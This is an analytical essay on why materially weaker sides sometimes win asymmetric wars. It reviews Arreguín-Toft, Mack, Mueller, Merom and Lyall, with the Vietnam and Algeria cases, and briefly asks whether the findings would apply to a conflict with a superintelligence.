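# Why materially weaker sides win wars, and whether this bears on a conflict with superintelligence

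## What counts as a weaker side winning, and how often it happens

An asymmetric conflict is an armed conflict in which one side has several times the other's material power. Material power means the resources for war that an outsider can count, such as population, armed forces, industry and money. Most colonial conquests, rebellions and great-power interventions in small countries fit this description. Political scientists study these wars as a group because the stronger side loses more of them than a simple theory of power predicts. The United States left Vietnam in 1973 without securing the independent, non-communist South Vietnam it had fought for, and the Soviet Union left Afghanistan in 1989 while the insurgents were still fighting.

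Very weak sides won nearly 30 percent of their wars between 1800 and 1998, according to Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001). They should almost never win if power brings victory, a simple theory that goes back to the Greek historian Thucydides. The 30 percent figure depends on how strength is measured, which cut-off is used and how the winner is decided, and someone else could reasonably have made any of these choices differently.

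Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, use "insurgency" for a protracted violent struggle by a non-state group against the authority that governs or occupies a territory. Guerrilla warfare is a way of fighting in which small mobile groups avoid pitched battle and depend on part of the population for food, information and recruits. Insurgents often fight this way, but some field regular armies, and some states turn to guerrilla warfare after their regular armies are beaten, as the Boer republics of southern Africa did against Britain in 1900. Resolve is how much loss and hardship a side will bear before it gives up its aim. No measure of material power includes it, because nobody can count it before the fighting starts. American planners in Vietnam assumed that the North would stop supporting the war in the South once its casualties reached a certain level, but they never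 found that level.

### Measuring strength

Arreguín-Toft multiplies each side's population by the size of its armed forces. He then halves the product for the stronger side, because a great power has commitments elsewhere and can rarely put everything into one war. The war counts as asymmetric if the halved figure is still at least five times the weaker side's:

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\times \text{population}_{\text{strong}}\times \text{forces}_{\text{strong}}}{\text{population}_{\text{weak}}\times \text{forces}_{\text{weak}}}\ \ge\ 5$$

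Before the halving this is a ratio of 10 to 1, which is why some writers describe the same cut-off as ten to one.

In the Vietnam War, for example, the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million under arms in 1965, while North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 under arms. Multiplying population by armed forces gives 485 trillion for the United States, halved to 242.5 trillion, and just under 4.9 trillion for North Vietnam, a ratio close to 50 to 1. Arreguín-Toft puts it at 49 to 1 for the two states alone and about 53 to 1 with the allies that sent combat troops. The measure counts all the strength a state could have used, regardless of how much the United States actually sent.

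Multiplying population by soldiers makes the gap between the two sides look wider than it is. The United States had roughly ten times North Vietnam's population and soldiers, which gives a ratio of fifty after halving. A state counts as the strong side at a ratio of about five, which takes only about 3.2 times its opponent's population and 3.2 times its soldiers. A war at that threshold is lopsided but far from hopeless for the smaller side.

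The measure also leaves out wealth, weapons and training. In the 2005 book that shares the article's title, Arreguín-Toft accepts that this distorts some cases (he mentions nuclear weapons, and the difference between sea and land powers) but judges the overall effect marginal. The distortion seems larger than that, because he counts the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 and the Six-Day War of 1967 as victories for the weaker side. Japan and Israel were smaller than their enemies, but both had modern, well-trained forces, and few people would consider either victory an upset like Vietnam.

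The main alternative is a broader index from Correlates of War, a long-running academic project that catalogues wars and the resources of states. Its *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* covers 1816 to 2022 and combines six quantities: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. For each year, the project calculates each state's share of the world total for each quantity. The average of a state's six shares is its score, called the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). A state with a tenth of the world total for every quantity would score 0.1.

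CINC captures industry, which Arreguín-Toft's product does not, but the project warns users that the quality of its data varies greatly between states and years. A mistyped figure for the size of Russia's armed forces in 2000 more than doubled Russia's score for that year, from 0.05 to 0.11, until the compilers caught it. A more awkward problem for this subject is that the index covers only states. Guerrilla movements have no CINC score, so a researcher comparing a government with its rebels has to measure the rebels' strength some other way.

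There is also no natural cut-off for how much weaker a side must be to count. The political scientist T. V. Paul, in a 1994 book on why weak states start wars, set the cut-off at 2 to 1. Lyall and Wilson call the ten-to-one rule arbitrary and choose their cases by how the weaker side fought instead of by a ratio.

### Deciding who won

Scholars who compile these datasets usually decide who won by asking whether each side got what it wanted politically, because counting battles would give a different winner in some of the best-known cases. By Arreguín-Toft's account, American forces had defeated North Vietnam militarily by 1969, and French troops using torture had quickly beaten the insurgents in the Battle of Algiers in 1957. The United States still withdrew, and France gave up Algeria.

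Lyall and Wilson define outcomes from the government's point of view. The government wins if it destroys the insurgent organization, or if the war ends without any political concession. It loses if it grants all or nearly all of the insurgents' demands, such as independence or the removal of the country's leaders. Anything in between is a draw. One of their examples is Colombia's settlement with the M-19 guerrillas, who gave up their weapons and became a political party. Lyall and Wilson have a good reason to ignore battlefield results, even apart from the poor quality of casualty figures, because guerrillas mostly try to outlast an army and keep the support of a population, and they can do this while losing nearly every engagement.

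The choice of rule begins to affect the totals when wars end in draws. Arreguín-Toft allows only two outcomes and codes stalemates and ongoing wars as losses for the strong side. This suits his question, which is why strong sides fail, but it means that a weak side's "win" is sometimes only the strong side's failure to win. His list has 44 wars with a known outcome that began in 1950 or later, and the strong side loses about half of them. Those losses include the Korean War, the 1965 war between India and Pakistan over Kashmir, and the fighting between Israel and Egypt in 1969–70, which all stopped at a ceasefire or armistice without a clear victor. Excluding these three as draws lowers the weak side's share of the victories by between three and four percentage points.

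The count also depends on when a researcher treats a war as over. The same list counts Sri Lanka's Tamil rebellion, dated 1983 to 1990, and Russia's war in Chechnya, dated 1994 to 1996, as defeats for the stronger side. But Sri Lanka's army destroyed the Tamil rebels in 2009, and Russia went back into Chechnya in 1999 and retook it.

Researchers who count only civil wars run into the same difficulty. Wedgwood Young and Florea (2025), in *Rethinking rebel victory in civil war*, gathered estimates of how many civil wars since 1945 ended in rebel victory. The estimates range from about 10 percent through 21 percent to as much as a third, depending on the dataset and how its compilers define victory. The lowest figure fits the data of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research group that counts a rebel victory only if the rebels oust the government or comprehensively defeat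 it (Kreutz 2021, *UCDP Conflict Termination Dataset Codebook*). A movement that fights its way to regional autonomy and signs a treaty is recorded under "peace agreement". The definition can also change which factors seem to explain success. Zhukov tested what helps governments in about 200 insurgencies since the early 1800s, and found that the apparent advantages of state power and regime type depended heavily on whether he defined success leniently or strictly.

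### The record since 1800

Arreguín-Toft's book covers 200 asymmetric wars between 1800 and 2003, of which the weaker side won 28.5 percent. He also breaks the results down by fifty-year period. The win counts in the table are calculated from his percentages and totals.

| Period | Asymmetric wars | Won by the weaker side | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 4 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 16 | 20.5% |
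| 1900–1949 | 43 | 15 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 22 | 51.2% |

The strong side won more than twice as many of these wars as the weak side, so power clearly matters a lot. The steady rise in the share in the last column is harder to explain. The threshold is the same in every period, so the share should not change like this if the ratio of power alone decided who won.

Between the second half of the nineteenth century and the second half of the twentieth, the weak side's wins rose from 16 to 22, while the strong side's fell from 62 to 21. The weak side's share of wins rose mostly because there were fewer of the wars that strong states used to win, many of them colonial campaigns. Seven of the strong-side losses since 1950 on Arreguín-Toft's list were wars of independence from France or Portugal, and few places remain where such a war could happen. Arreguín-Toft concedes that colonial wars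 may be a special case, but replies that they would still have to be special in a way that cancels the expected effect of power. The numbers are also small enough that coding one war the other way would shift the weak side's share in the later period by more than two percentage points, so its being above half means little.

A second dataset, built on different principles, shows the same trend. Lyall and Wilson collected 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 in which the rebels fought as guerrillas, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths and at least 100 casualties on each side. Great powers defeated the insurgents in about 81 percent of cases before the First World War and 40 percent after it. The figures for other states were similar, at 80 and 33 percent. The remaining 60 percent of the great powers' later wars includes draws as well as insurgent victories. The fall of about forty points is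 far too large to be explained by a few doubtful codings.

States' win rate against insurgents has probably fallen further than the recorded cases show. Lyall and Wilson found only 105 insurgencies from before 1900 and are sure that this is an undercount, especially where a government destroyed the rebels and their society so thoroughly that few records survive. Those cases would all be state victories, so adding them would raise the nineteenth-century win rate.

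Arreguín-Toft attributes the trend to mismatched strategies, while Lyall and Wilson attribute it to mechanized armies that cannot tell insurgents from civilians. The trend could also reflect a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the wars that happened are not a random sample of those that could have happened.

### Newer counts

Arreguín-Toft's data, grouped into fifty-year periods, end in 1999. He left out the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq because the new period was less than five years old when he wrote. Later researchers have mostly counted something different, usually all armed conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths in a year, regardless of the balance of power between the sides, so their figures do not directly extend his.

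Victories of any kind have become rarer. According to *Behind the Evolution to a Less Peaceful World*, published by Vision of Humanity, part of the think tank the Institute for Economics and Peace, 49 percent of armed conflicts ended in a decisive military victory in the 1970s and fewer than 9 percent did in the 2010s. Vision of Humanity's *The Rise of Endless Wars* reports that the decline affected both governments and rebels, and that the share of conflicts that died down without a settlement or a victor rose from around 20 percent to nearly 70 percent over the same decades.

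Negotiated endings have not filled the gap. Balcells and Kalyvas, in *Does Warfare Matter*, found that civil wars were becoming harder for governments but also more likely to end in some kind of settlement. That fits the 1990s well, but by the 2010s only 4 percent of conflicts ended in a formal peace agreement, down from 23 percent in the 1970s. The number of unfinished wars keeps growing. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most in data going back to 1946, and 13 of them caused more than 1,000 battle deaths that year.

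Whether the trend has held therefore depends on how draws are counted. Arreguín-Toft counts every stalemate and every unfinished war as a loss for the strong side, and under that rule the 2010s would probably continue the trend. Under Uppsala's stricter rule, the weaker side's outright victories have become less common. Some of the conflicts that died down may also be successes for governments. Kreutz notes that fighting can drop below the threshold because an army has largely beaten the rebels or because the rebels have turned to other methods, and the data do not separate the two. The safest reading is that strong sides still fail to win a large share of their wars, but that these failures are less and less often outright defeats.

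Two questions follow. The first is whether superior power reliably predicts who wins a war, after accounting for what each side wanted, how it fought and which wars took place at all. The second is whether the answer would hold for a conflict with a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including strategy. Every war in these datasets had people on both sides, and a superintelligence might share few of their needs and limits.

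## The view that the side with more at stake outlasts the other

Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, argues that the weaker side can win because it has more at stake and so puts up with the war for longer. France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of about 15,000 men, but by 1954 it had nearly 200,000 troops there and still lost. This was partly because the Vietnamese no longer met a modern army in open battle on its own terms, but Mack thought this explained only why they avoided losing. He used the difference in stakes to explain why insurgents in Indochina, Algeria, Cyprus and Aden got what they wanted from great powers whose homelands they could not invade.

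### Mack's argument

The argument starts from the fact that only the great power can invade the other side. If the insurgents destroy one of its armies, it can send another. The defeat at Dien Bien Phu persuaded France to leave Indochina, though it involved only 3 percent of the French forces there. Insurgents can therefore win only if the great power's government loses the political ability to continue the war.

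The war is therefore total for the insurgents and limited for the great power. Defeat would leave the insurgents under foreign rule, and occupation tends to unite groups that had little in common. Mack's exception is Malaya, where the insurgents were Chinese and had a deep quarrel with the Malays. The great power will survive even if it loses. Its government could not persuade the public to mobilize fully, and sees no need to try, because it expects to win easily. Even at their peak in 1968, American troops in Vietnam amounted to only about a quarter of one percent of the American population.

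A country fighting for its survival puts the war ahead of everything else. In a limited war, military spending competes with welfare programmes, low taxes and whatever else ministers and voters want. This hardly matters if the war is short. If it drags on, the government may have to raise taxes or draft young men, and the people affected ask what the sacrifice is for. Soldiers ask too, and Mack points to the mutinies and desertions among American troops during their last years in Vietnam. Moral objections also carry more weight when national survival is not in question. Mack contrasts the British public's acceptance of the firebombing of Dresden with the protests against the use of napalm in Vietnam.

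Sending more troops does not resolve this difficulty. An army that spreads out to control the countryside leaves small garrisons that guerrillas can attack, while one that concentrates leaves most of the country unguarded. Enough soldiers to do both would solve the military problem but increase opposition at home, and withdrawing some of them to calm the public would make the military problem worse. Mack took this point from Mao Zedong and Vo Nguyen Giap, the North Vietnamese commander, and concluded that insurgents should try to provoke a great power into sending more troops.

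Eventually the quarrel over the war becomes a problem in itself, because it uses up time and goodwill that the government needs for other things. The faction that wants to withdraw grows until it prevails, and the army goes home without having lost on the battlefield.

### Algeria, 1954–1962

Algeria is the best case for Mack's argument because France won most of the fighting. The war began in November 1954 with the first attacks by the National Liberation Front (FLN). France governed northern Algeria as part of the republic, and about a million European settlers lived there. François Mitterrand, then interior minister and on the left of French politics, said within days that "the only negotiation is war".

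The FLN did not yet have a mass following. By Mack's account, French repression created one, and as the rebellion spread the French responded with harsher methods and more troops, eventually 400,000. They also offered concessions, including some of the FLN's original demands, but by then the FLN was asking for much more.

In 1957 General Jacques Massu's paratroopers won the Battle of Algiers by breaking up the FLN's network in the capital, and the FLN never regained the military initiative. But the paratroopers' widespread use of torture helped set off opposition to the war in France. In May 1958 settlers and army officers revolted because they feared the government would negotiate, and the crisis brought Charles de Gaulle to power. De Gaulle negotiated too, and by 1962 he had granted everything the FLN had asked for at the start and some things it had not thought to ask for. Most French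 people supported him. The French army, part of which had attempted a coup to stop him, spent its last months in Algeria hunting down the OAS, a terrorist organization of diehard settlers.

Mack thinks the French public objected to the war more because they were tired of its toll on France than because Algerians were suffering. He does not think they came to agree with the FLN, for which most had no more sympathy than most Americans had for the Vietnamese communists.

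The sequence fits the theory closely, but it raises a problem with the word "stake". Few French politicians in 1954 would have said that France had little at stake in Algeria. By 1962 most voters were willing to let it go, although the territory and the settlers were the same. So a side's stake can shrink during a war, and Mack's theory is mostly about how this happens to the stronger side.

### How much loss a side will accept

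If resolve can make up for weakness, the more determined side should often beat a stronger one. Rosen (1972), in *War power and the willingness to suffer*, looked at 40 international wars and found that the stronger side was still the favourite against an opponent more willing to suffer, by about 60 to 40. The weaker side's chances were still much better than they would be if only power counted. With at most 40 wars, though, a 60 to 40 split is hard to distinguish from an even one.

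*The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam* (Mueller, 1980) examines how unusual the Vietnamese communists' resolve was. The American strategy relied on that resolve having a limit. The United States did not intend to overthrow the government in the North, so North Vietnam could give up the South and survive. American officials hoped the North would let the war fade away, as the defeated guerrillas had in Greece, the Philippines and Malaya, or accept a settlement like the one in Korea. They also hoped the Soviet Union would tire of the expense and press North Vietnam to compromise.

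Mueller measured how much punishment the communists took by estimating their dead as a share of their population. The official American count for 1965 to 1974 was 950,765, but hardly anyone believed it because officers had every reason to inflate it. Mueller settled on 500,000 to 600,000, close to the half million that Giap conceded in a 1969 interview, six years before the war ended. He divided this by 20 million, the population of the North plus the southerners he judged loyal to it, and got 2.5 to 3 percent. He compared this share with those from earlier wars using a catalogue by J. David Singer and Melvin Small, an early product of the Correlates of War project.

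| Side | War | Battle deaths as a share of prewar population |
|---|---|---|
| Paraguay | Chaco War, 1932–35 | 5.6% |
| Germany | Second World War | 4.4% |
| Soviet Union | Second World War | 4.4% |
| France | First World War | 3.3% |
| Vietnamese communists | Vietnam War | 2.5–3% |
| Britain | First World War | 2.0% |
| Japan | Second World War | 1.4% |
| United States | Second World War | 0.3% |

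Hardly any of the hundreds of participants in the catalogue's 100 wars lost as much as 2 percent of their population. The Vietnamese figure depends on which population is used. Dividing by all of the roughly 30 million Vietnamese would lower it to between 1.7 and 2 percent, which is still higher than Japan's. About 46,500 Americans died in battle in Vietnam, or 0.024 percent of a population of 194 million. On Mueller's estimate, the communists lost more than a hundred times as large a share of their people and kept fighting.

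Mueller concludes that the American planners made a reasonable bet and lost because their opponent was exceptional. He credits the communists' discipline and organization, and their soldiers' firm belief that they could not lose. This fits poorly with Mack's theory, which should apply to any insurgents facing occupation by a great power. The comparison with Japan fits poorly too. Japan faced unconditional surrender, a worse outcome than anything the United States demanded of North Vietnam, yet gave up at about half the proportional loss. But Japan, unlike the Vietnamese communists, had run out of ways to win by then, and a large stake is a reason to keep fighting only while there is some prospect of success.

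### A model of endurance

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how resolve and survival work together. Each side has a stake, which is the total loss it will accept before it gives up. The weak side also has a limited stock of means, such as fighters and weapons, and has to stop when these run out, even if it would accept more losses. The strong side has far more means than it would choose to spend, so only its stake limits it.

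| | Stake | Loss per year | Would quit after | Means | Means run out after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong side | 10 | 2 | 5 years | no practical limit | – |
| Weak side, fighting in the open | 200 | 20 | 10 years | 80 | 4 years |
| Weak side, in hiding | 200 | 8 | 25 years | 80 | 10 years |

When the weak side fights in the open, it is willing to fight twice as long as the strong side, but it loses because its means run out in the fourth year. If hiding cuts its losses to 8 a year, it can fight for 10 years, and the strong side withdraws after 5. The weak side's resolve therefore helps only if it can survive until the strong side withdraws, and raising its stake from 200 to 2,000 would change neither result.

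The winner depends on how many units the weak side loses for each unit the strong side loses. The strong side wins if

$$\frac{\text{weak side's yearly loss}}{\text{strong side's yearly loss}} > \frac{\text{weak side's means}}{\text{strong side's stake}} = \frac{80}{10} = 8$$

In the open the ratio is 10 to 1, and in hiding it is 4 to 1. The ratio also explains why escalation can fail. If the strong side sends more troops and both sides' losses double, the same side wins in half the time. Escalation changes the winner only if it raises the weak side's losses by a larger proportion than the strong side's.

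The Sudanese army that fought the British at Omdurman in 1898 is an example of the first case. It attacked modern weapons head-on, and its courage made no difference. Vietnam looks more like the second. Mueller cites Defense Department analysts who worked out that the United States could not physically use up the North's supply of young men, though some American generals thought it could. If the analysts were right, the United States could win only by breaking the North's will, which was the North's greatest strength.

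The model leaves out several features of real wars. Real insurgents replace their losses with new recruits and with external support (arms, money, troops or sanctuary from another state). Stakes also change during a war, as France's did. A government that knew all the numbers in advance would never start a war that it was going to abandon in the fifth year. Great powers presumably enter such wars because they expect them to be short. The political scientist Patricia Sullivan traces this misjudgement to the kind of aim they are pursuing.

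### Whether democracies are worse at these wars

Mack's theory relies on opposition at home, so it seems to imply that democracies should do worse than dictatorships, which can ban protest and hide casualties. In *How Democracies Lose Small Wars*, Merom (2003) argues that they do. He studied France in Algeria, Israel in Lebanon and the United States in Vietnam. He thinks that winning such a war takes a willingness to accept casualties and to inflict them brutally, and that educated citizens in a democracy object to both.

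The trouble begins when the state needs something from society, such as conscripts, a condition Merom calls instrumental dependence. A gap then opens between what the state thinks the war requires and what part of the educated middle class will tolerate. In a democracy these people can publish, organize and vote, and Merom thinks a fairly small minority is enough to move the contest from the battlefield into public debate. The process does not start without this dependence, and Quiggin (2004), in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars*, a review of the book, gives the American invasion of Grenada in 1983 as an example. Professional forces with spare capacity can finish such a small operation before opposition has time to form.

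Merom goes further and claims that other kinds of state are not prone to losing small wars. In his review of *How Democracies Lose Small Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2005) quotes the passage making this claim as central to the book. Three cases of democracies failing in such wars cannot establish the claim, because they include no dictatorships for comparison.

*Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents* (Lyall 2010) makes the same criticism of the earlier research as a whole, and adds that democracies and dictatorships tend to fight different wars. Democracies usually fight insurgents abroad, as occupiers by choice, while most dictatorships fight rebels at home. Democracies might therefore lose more often because of the kind of war they fight. Using data on insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, Lyall matched democracies with dictatorships in similar circumstances and found no relationship between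 democracy and either the outcome or the length of the war.

A simpler count also shows no clear advantage for dictatorships. In a RAND Corporation study cited by War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, autocracies won 16 of 40 insurgencies outright and lost 12, a record almost as good as democracies'.

Newer work leaves the question of endurance more open. *Democratic victory and war duration* (2025) starts from the observation that democracies seem less likely to win the longer a war lasts. Mack's theory would predict this, but it could also be a selection effect, because if democracies win their easy wars quickly, the wars still going after several years will be the hard ones. In a conference paper, Horowitz compared several mechanisms by which regime type might affect the length of civil wars and found the least support for differences in tolerance of the war's losses.

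A roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, discusses Jonathan Caverley's different explanation for why democracies do badly. He argues that voters prefer armies that use expensive equipment in place of soldiers. Such armies spare voters' lives but fight insurgents inefficiently. On this view, the public's dislike of casualties affects how the army fights, so a democracy can do badly even if its government remains willing to fight.

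Lyall's test is the best evidence on the question, and it damages Merom's theory far more than Mack's. Mack had already argued that regime type was secondary, because people compete for resources under any political system. His example was Portugal, a dictatorship fighting to keep its African colonies. The public could not protest, but thousands emigrated, and the ruling elite was split between those who wanted to keep the empire and those who wanted closer ties with Western Europe. A coup overthrew the regime in the spring of 1974, after Mack had finished the main text of his article. He added that the new government was moving towards withdrawal.

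### Objections and replies

Strong states often care intensely about these wars. In 1965, nearly everyone in Washington agreed that keeping the communists out of South Vietnam was vital. David Halberstam, a reporter who later became a prominent critic of the war, wrote that year that Vietnam was perhaps one of only five or six countries truly vital to American interests. Mack replies that a government's opinion of the stakes is not decisive. Opponents of the war have their own opinion, and the outcome depends on how much political strength they can gather. This fits what happened in the United States after 1968.

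The stronger side's stake can also shrink for reasons unrelated to the insurgents. Mueller points out that the Indonesian communists' defeat in late 1965 and China's turn inward during the Cultural Revolution made a communist sweep through Southeast Asia much less likely. South Vietnam became less important to the United States just as the war was becoming more expensive. This weakens the case that attrition alone caused the American withdrawal.

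Soviet interventions in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 look like counterexamples, since the great power won both times. Mack answers that Soviet leaders saw a serious threat to their security and crushed resistance before the costs could build up. Similarly, he argues that settlers who hold power themselves, as in Rhodesia, have nowhere to withdraw to, so the war is total for both sides and the insurgents lose their advantage. These replies are reasonable, but they narrow the theory to wars in which the great power does not care too much and the insurgents survive the opening campaign, by which point they have already achieved much of what they need to win.

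A more damaging objection is that researchers often infer resolve from the result. In a comment published with Mueller's article, Richard Betts argued that Mueller had underestimated North Vietnam's stake. The communists saw the South as part of their own country, so reunification may have been close to an absolute goal for them. Mueller replied that the losses they were willing to accept certainly suggested this. But explaining a side's endurance by its resolve is circular if the only evidence of that resolve is that the side kept fighting.

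Mack has a better answer to this than Mueller does. In Mack's theory, the difference in stakes comes from who can invade whom, which anyone can see before the war starts. But the theory then predicts too many upsets. Nineteenth-century Africans and Asians could not invade Europe either, and they usually lost. Mack says that those wars ended too quickly to become divisive, and that the longer Boer War and the Irish rebellion of 1916–22 did arouse opposition in Britain, but Britain still won the Boer War.

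Mack also chose his main cases from wars that great powers had lost. He thought there were too few such conflicts for statistics, and he offered a framework for studying them without claiming to have tested it. Yet he concludes that internal dissent was the cause every time insurgents forced a great power to withdraw. His own account of Indonesia does not fit this conclusion, because he calls the American threat to cut off Marshall Plan aid to the Netherlands the critical factor there. Larisa Deriglazova later tested the thesis against two conflict databases in *Great Powers, Small Wars* (2014) and found support for it. Her case studies are less convincing, because she pairs Britain's colonial wars after 1945 with the American war in Iraq. The reviewer Ian Bertram pointed out that Britain was in decline during its wars while the United States was at the height of its power, so it is hard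 to separate the effect of the stakes from that of a shrinking empire.

Mack made one forecast that later events could test. When he wrote, the Irish Republican Army (IRA) was undefeated and campaigns for withdrawal from Northern Ireland were gaining support in England. He thought that Britain would leave and that the only questions left were when and how. But the British army's operation there lasted until 2007, and Northern Ireland is still part of the United Kingdom. Under the endurance model, a possible reason is that the yearly burden on Britain stayed low enough for successive governments to bear. Mack could have accepted that explanation, but his theory gave him no way to say beforehand how low the burden had to be.

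## The view that mismatched strategies defeat the strong

A determined weak side still loses if the strong side can destroy it quickly. Arreguín-Toft argues that whether this happens depends on how the two sides' strategies match. He accepts Mack's point that strong states often abandon these wars for political reasons, but he thinks the political trouble starts only when a war lasts much longer than the government promised. He set out to explain why some lopsided wars end in weeks and others last a decade, which Mack's theory does not explain.

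### The four pairings

A strategy, in this theory, is a plan for using armed forces to reach a military or political goal. A direct strategy attacks the opponent's capacity to fight, and an indirect one attacks its will. The strong side can use a direct attack to try to capture or destroy the enemy's army, or it can use barbarism. Barbarism is Arreguín-Toft's term for the systematic violation of the laws of war, chiefly violence against civilians. It covers murder, torture, concentration camps and the bombing of targets with no military value. The weak side can use its army in a direct defence to stop the attacker from taking territory and cities, or it can use guerrilla warfare.

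He calls a war same-approach if both sides fight directly or both fight indirectly, and opposite-approach if one side fights directly and the other indirectly. The scheme assumes that the strong side is the attacker, although the weaker side started at least eleven of the wars on his list.

| | Weak side uses direct defence | Weak side uses guerrilla warfare |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong side uses direct attack** | Strong side should win, quickly | Weak side should win, slowly |
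| **Strong side uses barbarism** | Weak side should win, slowly | Strong side should win |

When a direct attack meets a direct defence, the armies fight in the open and the stronger one usually wins quickly. Both sides also tend to agree on what counts as losing. In 1870 France had the terrain and the popular support for a guerrilla war against Prussia, and its leaders considered one after their defeat at Sedan. They surrendered instead when they were about to lose Paris.

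Guerrillas avoid that kind of battle. They retreat when the attacker advances and raid its supply lines when it stops. To keep this up, they need the population's support and a refuge, such as mountains, forest or a friendly country's border region. Because the attacker's soldiers struggle to tell fighters from civilians, they kill many civilians, which brings the guerrillas recruits. The strategy does the weak side great harm, because guerrillas cannot defend fixed places and so leave their farms, towns and families in enemy hands, but it gains them time. A government that promised a quick victory over a tiny opponent has to escalate, which costs more, or look incompetent, and either way the pressure to leave grows.

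An attacker can also bypass the defending army and punish the civilians behind it, in the past with sieges and blockades and more recently with bombing. Arreguín-Toft expects this to fail because it takes a long time and tends to strengthen civilians' will to resist instead of breaking it, as German bombing did in London.

Violence against civilians works differently against guerrillas because they depend on those civilians. An attacker that kills, deports or locks up enough civilians can leave the guerrillas unable to fight.

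This last pairing, barbarism against guerrillas, fits the scheme badly. Barbarism counts as indirect because it attacks the enemy's will, but Arreguín-Toft explains its success against guerrillas by saying that it destroys their capacity. If so, the strong side wins because it destroys what the guerrillas depend on, not because the two strategies are alike. The rule that similar strategies favour the strong therefore combines two claims, one about armies in open battle and one about violence against civilians, and evidence for the first does not support the second.

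### The test

To test the theory, Arreguín-Toft examined each asymmetric war in the Correlates of War catalogue from 1800 to 1998 and classified both sides' strategies. He classified an attack as direct if the strong side tried to destroy the enemy's forces or seize places the enemy valued. He classified it as barbarism only if the strong side systematically targeted civilians, used illegal weapons, or kept bombing after its own assessments cast serious doubt on whether the bombing was working. He classified the weak side's strategy as guerrilla warfare if it tried to inflict losses while avoiding pitched battles. He had enough information to classify 173 wars.

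Strong sides won 76 percent of the same-approach wars, and weak sides won 63 percent of the opposite-approach wars. If the pairing made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance less than once in a thousand samples. Same-approach wars lasted an average of 2.69 years and opposite-approach wars 4.86 years, which also fits the theory. Foreign help does not account for the result, because even without it, weak sides were about three times as likely to win an opposite-approach war as a same-approach one.

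However, the tables in Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book show only 22 opposite-approach wars, compared with 151 same-approach wars. The weak side won 14 of the 22, so if three of those wins had been losses, the two sides would have been even.

Some of the classifications are also debatable. A footnote in the 2001 article puts Vietnam among the opposite-approach wars, but the appendix lists it as same-approach, along with France's wars in Indochina and Algeria, the Soviet war in Afghanistan and Russia's war in Chechnya of 1994–96. The strong side lost all five, so several of the best-known guerrilla successes count as evidence against the theory. If all five were moved to the other group, the weak side would have won 19 of 27 opposite-approach wars (70 percent) and 30 of 146 same-approach wars (21 percent), which would improve the theory's record. The theory may therefore be better than its published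 figures suggest, but it is worrying that such famous wars could go in either group.

Some wars are hard to classify because they involved more than one pairing of strategies. In 29 of the 173 wars, one pairing followed another, and Arreguín-Toft classified these by the final pairing. In ten, several pairings ran at the same time, and he used the one he thought had decided the war on balance. He argues that this makes the test harder for his theory to pass, because strong states have more means to recover from a bad start, and counting each war only once hides their early failures. When he counted each pairing separately, the weak side won 78 percent of the opposite-approach pairings and 23 percent of the same-approach ones. That result is stronger but relies on even more judgement, since someone who already knows the theory has to decide who won each phase.

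Neither comparison shows that strategy caused the result, because commanders choose strategies to suit their circumstances. A weak side with mountains to hide in and a loyal population is more likely to turn to guerrilla warfare, and those advantages would help it however it fought. The strong side's choice depends partly on how the enemy fights. *Civilized Barbarism*, an article on colonial violence, argues that colonial armies had an incentive to use scorched-earth tactics because their enemies used mobility and local knowledge to avoid battle.

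Arreguín-Toft did try one controlled experiment, which he described in a comment on Richardson's *Book Review* (2011) of the book. He ran sets of 100 plays in a computer game of American football, where both teams have the same number of players, and changed only the pairing of tactics. The pairing had a statistically significant effect. He left the experiment out of the book because his advisers and editors thought a football simulation would damage his credibility. They were probably right, since such a game can only reproduce its designers' beliefs about football.

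### Vietnam, 1965–1973

Vietnam was the strongest case for Mack's theory, so Arreguín-Toft chose it as a hard test of his own. He describes the American war as four roughly simultaneous contests.

Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam, lasted from March 1965 until a week before the presidential election of November 1968. The United States wanted to hurt the North enough that it would stop supporting the guerrillas in the South. The North defended itself directly, with fighter aircraft, radar and anti-aircraft missiles. Reports by Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, indicated that destroying the targets had no military value. Arreguín-Toft classes the bombing after those reports as barbarism, because it went on killing civilians to no purpose. The North never considered changing its aims, and the United States gave up the campaign.

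On the ground in South Vietnam, American troops fought pitched battles against North Vietnamese regulars and the larger units of the Viet Cong, the southern communist guerrillas. This was a direct attack against a direct defence, and the Americans won overwhelmingly. North Vietnam's leaders studied the battles and concluded that American firepower would destroy their units unless those units had a huge local advantage. They began to fight at very close range, where American commanders could not safely use aircraft or artillery, and shifted more of their resources into the guerrilla war.

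The US Army at first fought the guerrillas with the methods it had trained for. Its units searched for concentrations of Viet Cong and relied on artillery and air strikes to destroy them. The strikes killed many civilians and alienated people who might have helped the Americans, so the guerrillas slowly gained ground. The Marines did better in the far north of South Vietnam, where they stationed platoons alongside village militias and gradually widened the area they patrolled. But their method was slow, and its success drew attention to the South Vietnamese government's failure to protect its citizens.

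The fourth contest pitted harsher American methods against the same guerrillas. The Strategic Hamlets programme forced villagers into fortified settlements to separate them from the guerrillas. It failed, largely because officials embezzled the funds and did not deliver the weapons. The Phoenix programme hunted down and killed Viet Cong leaders, and a later Vietnamese foreign minister admitted that it had wiped out many communist bases in the South. Arreguín-Toft counts both programmes as mild barbarism and scores the contest as an American win.

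He also suggests that Phoenix may have provoked the Tet Offensive, the communists' disastrous nationwide attack of early 1968. This is unlikely, because Phoenix was just starting when the offensive began. The dates of the Strategic Hamlets programme don't fit either, since it ran mostly in 1962 and 1963, before American combat troops arrived.

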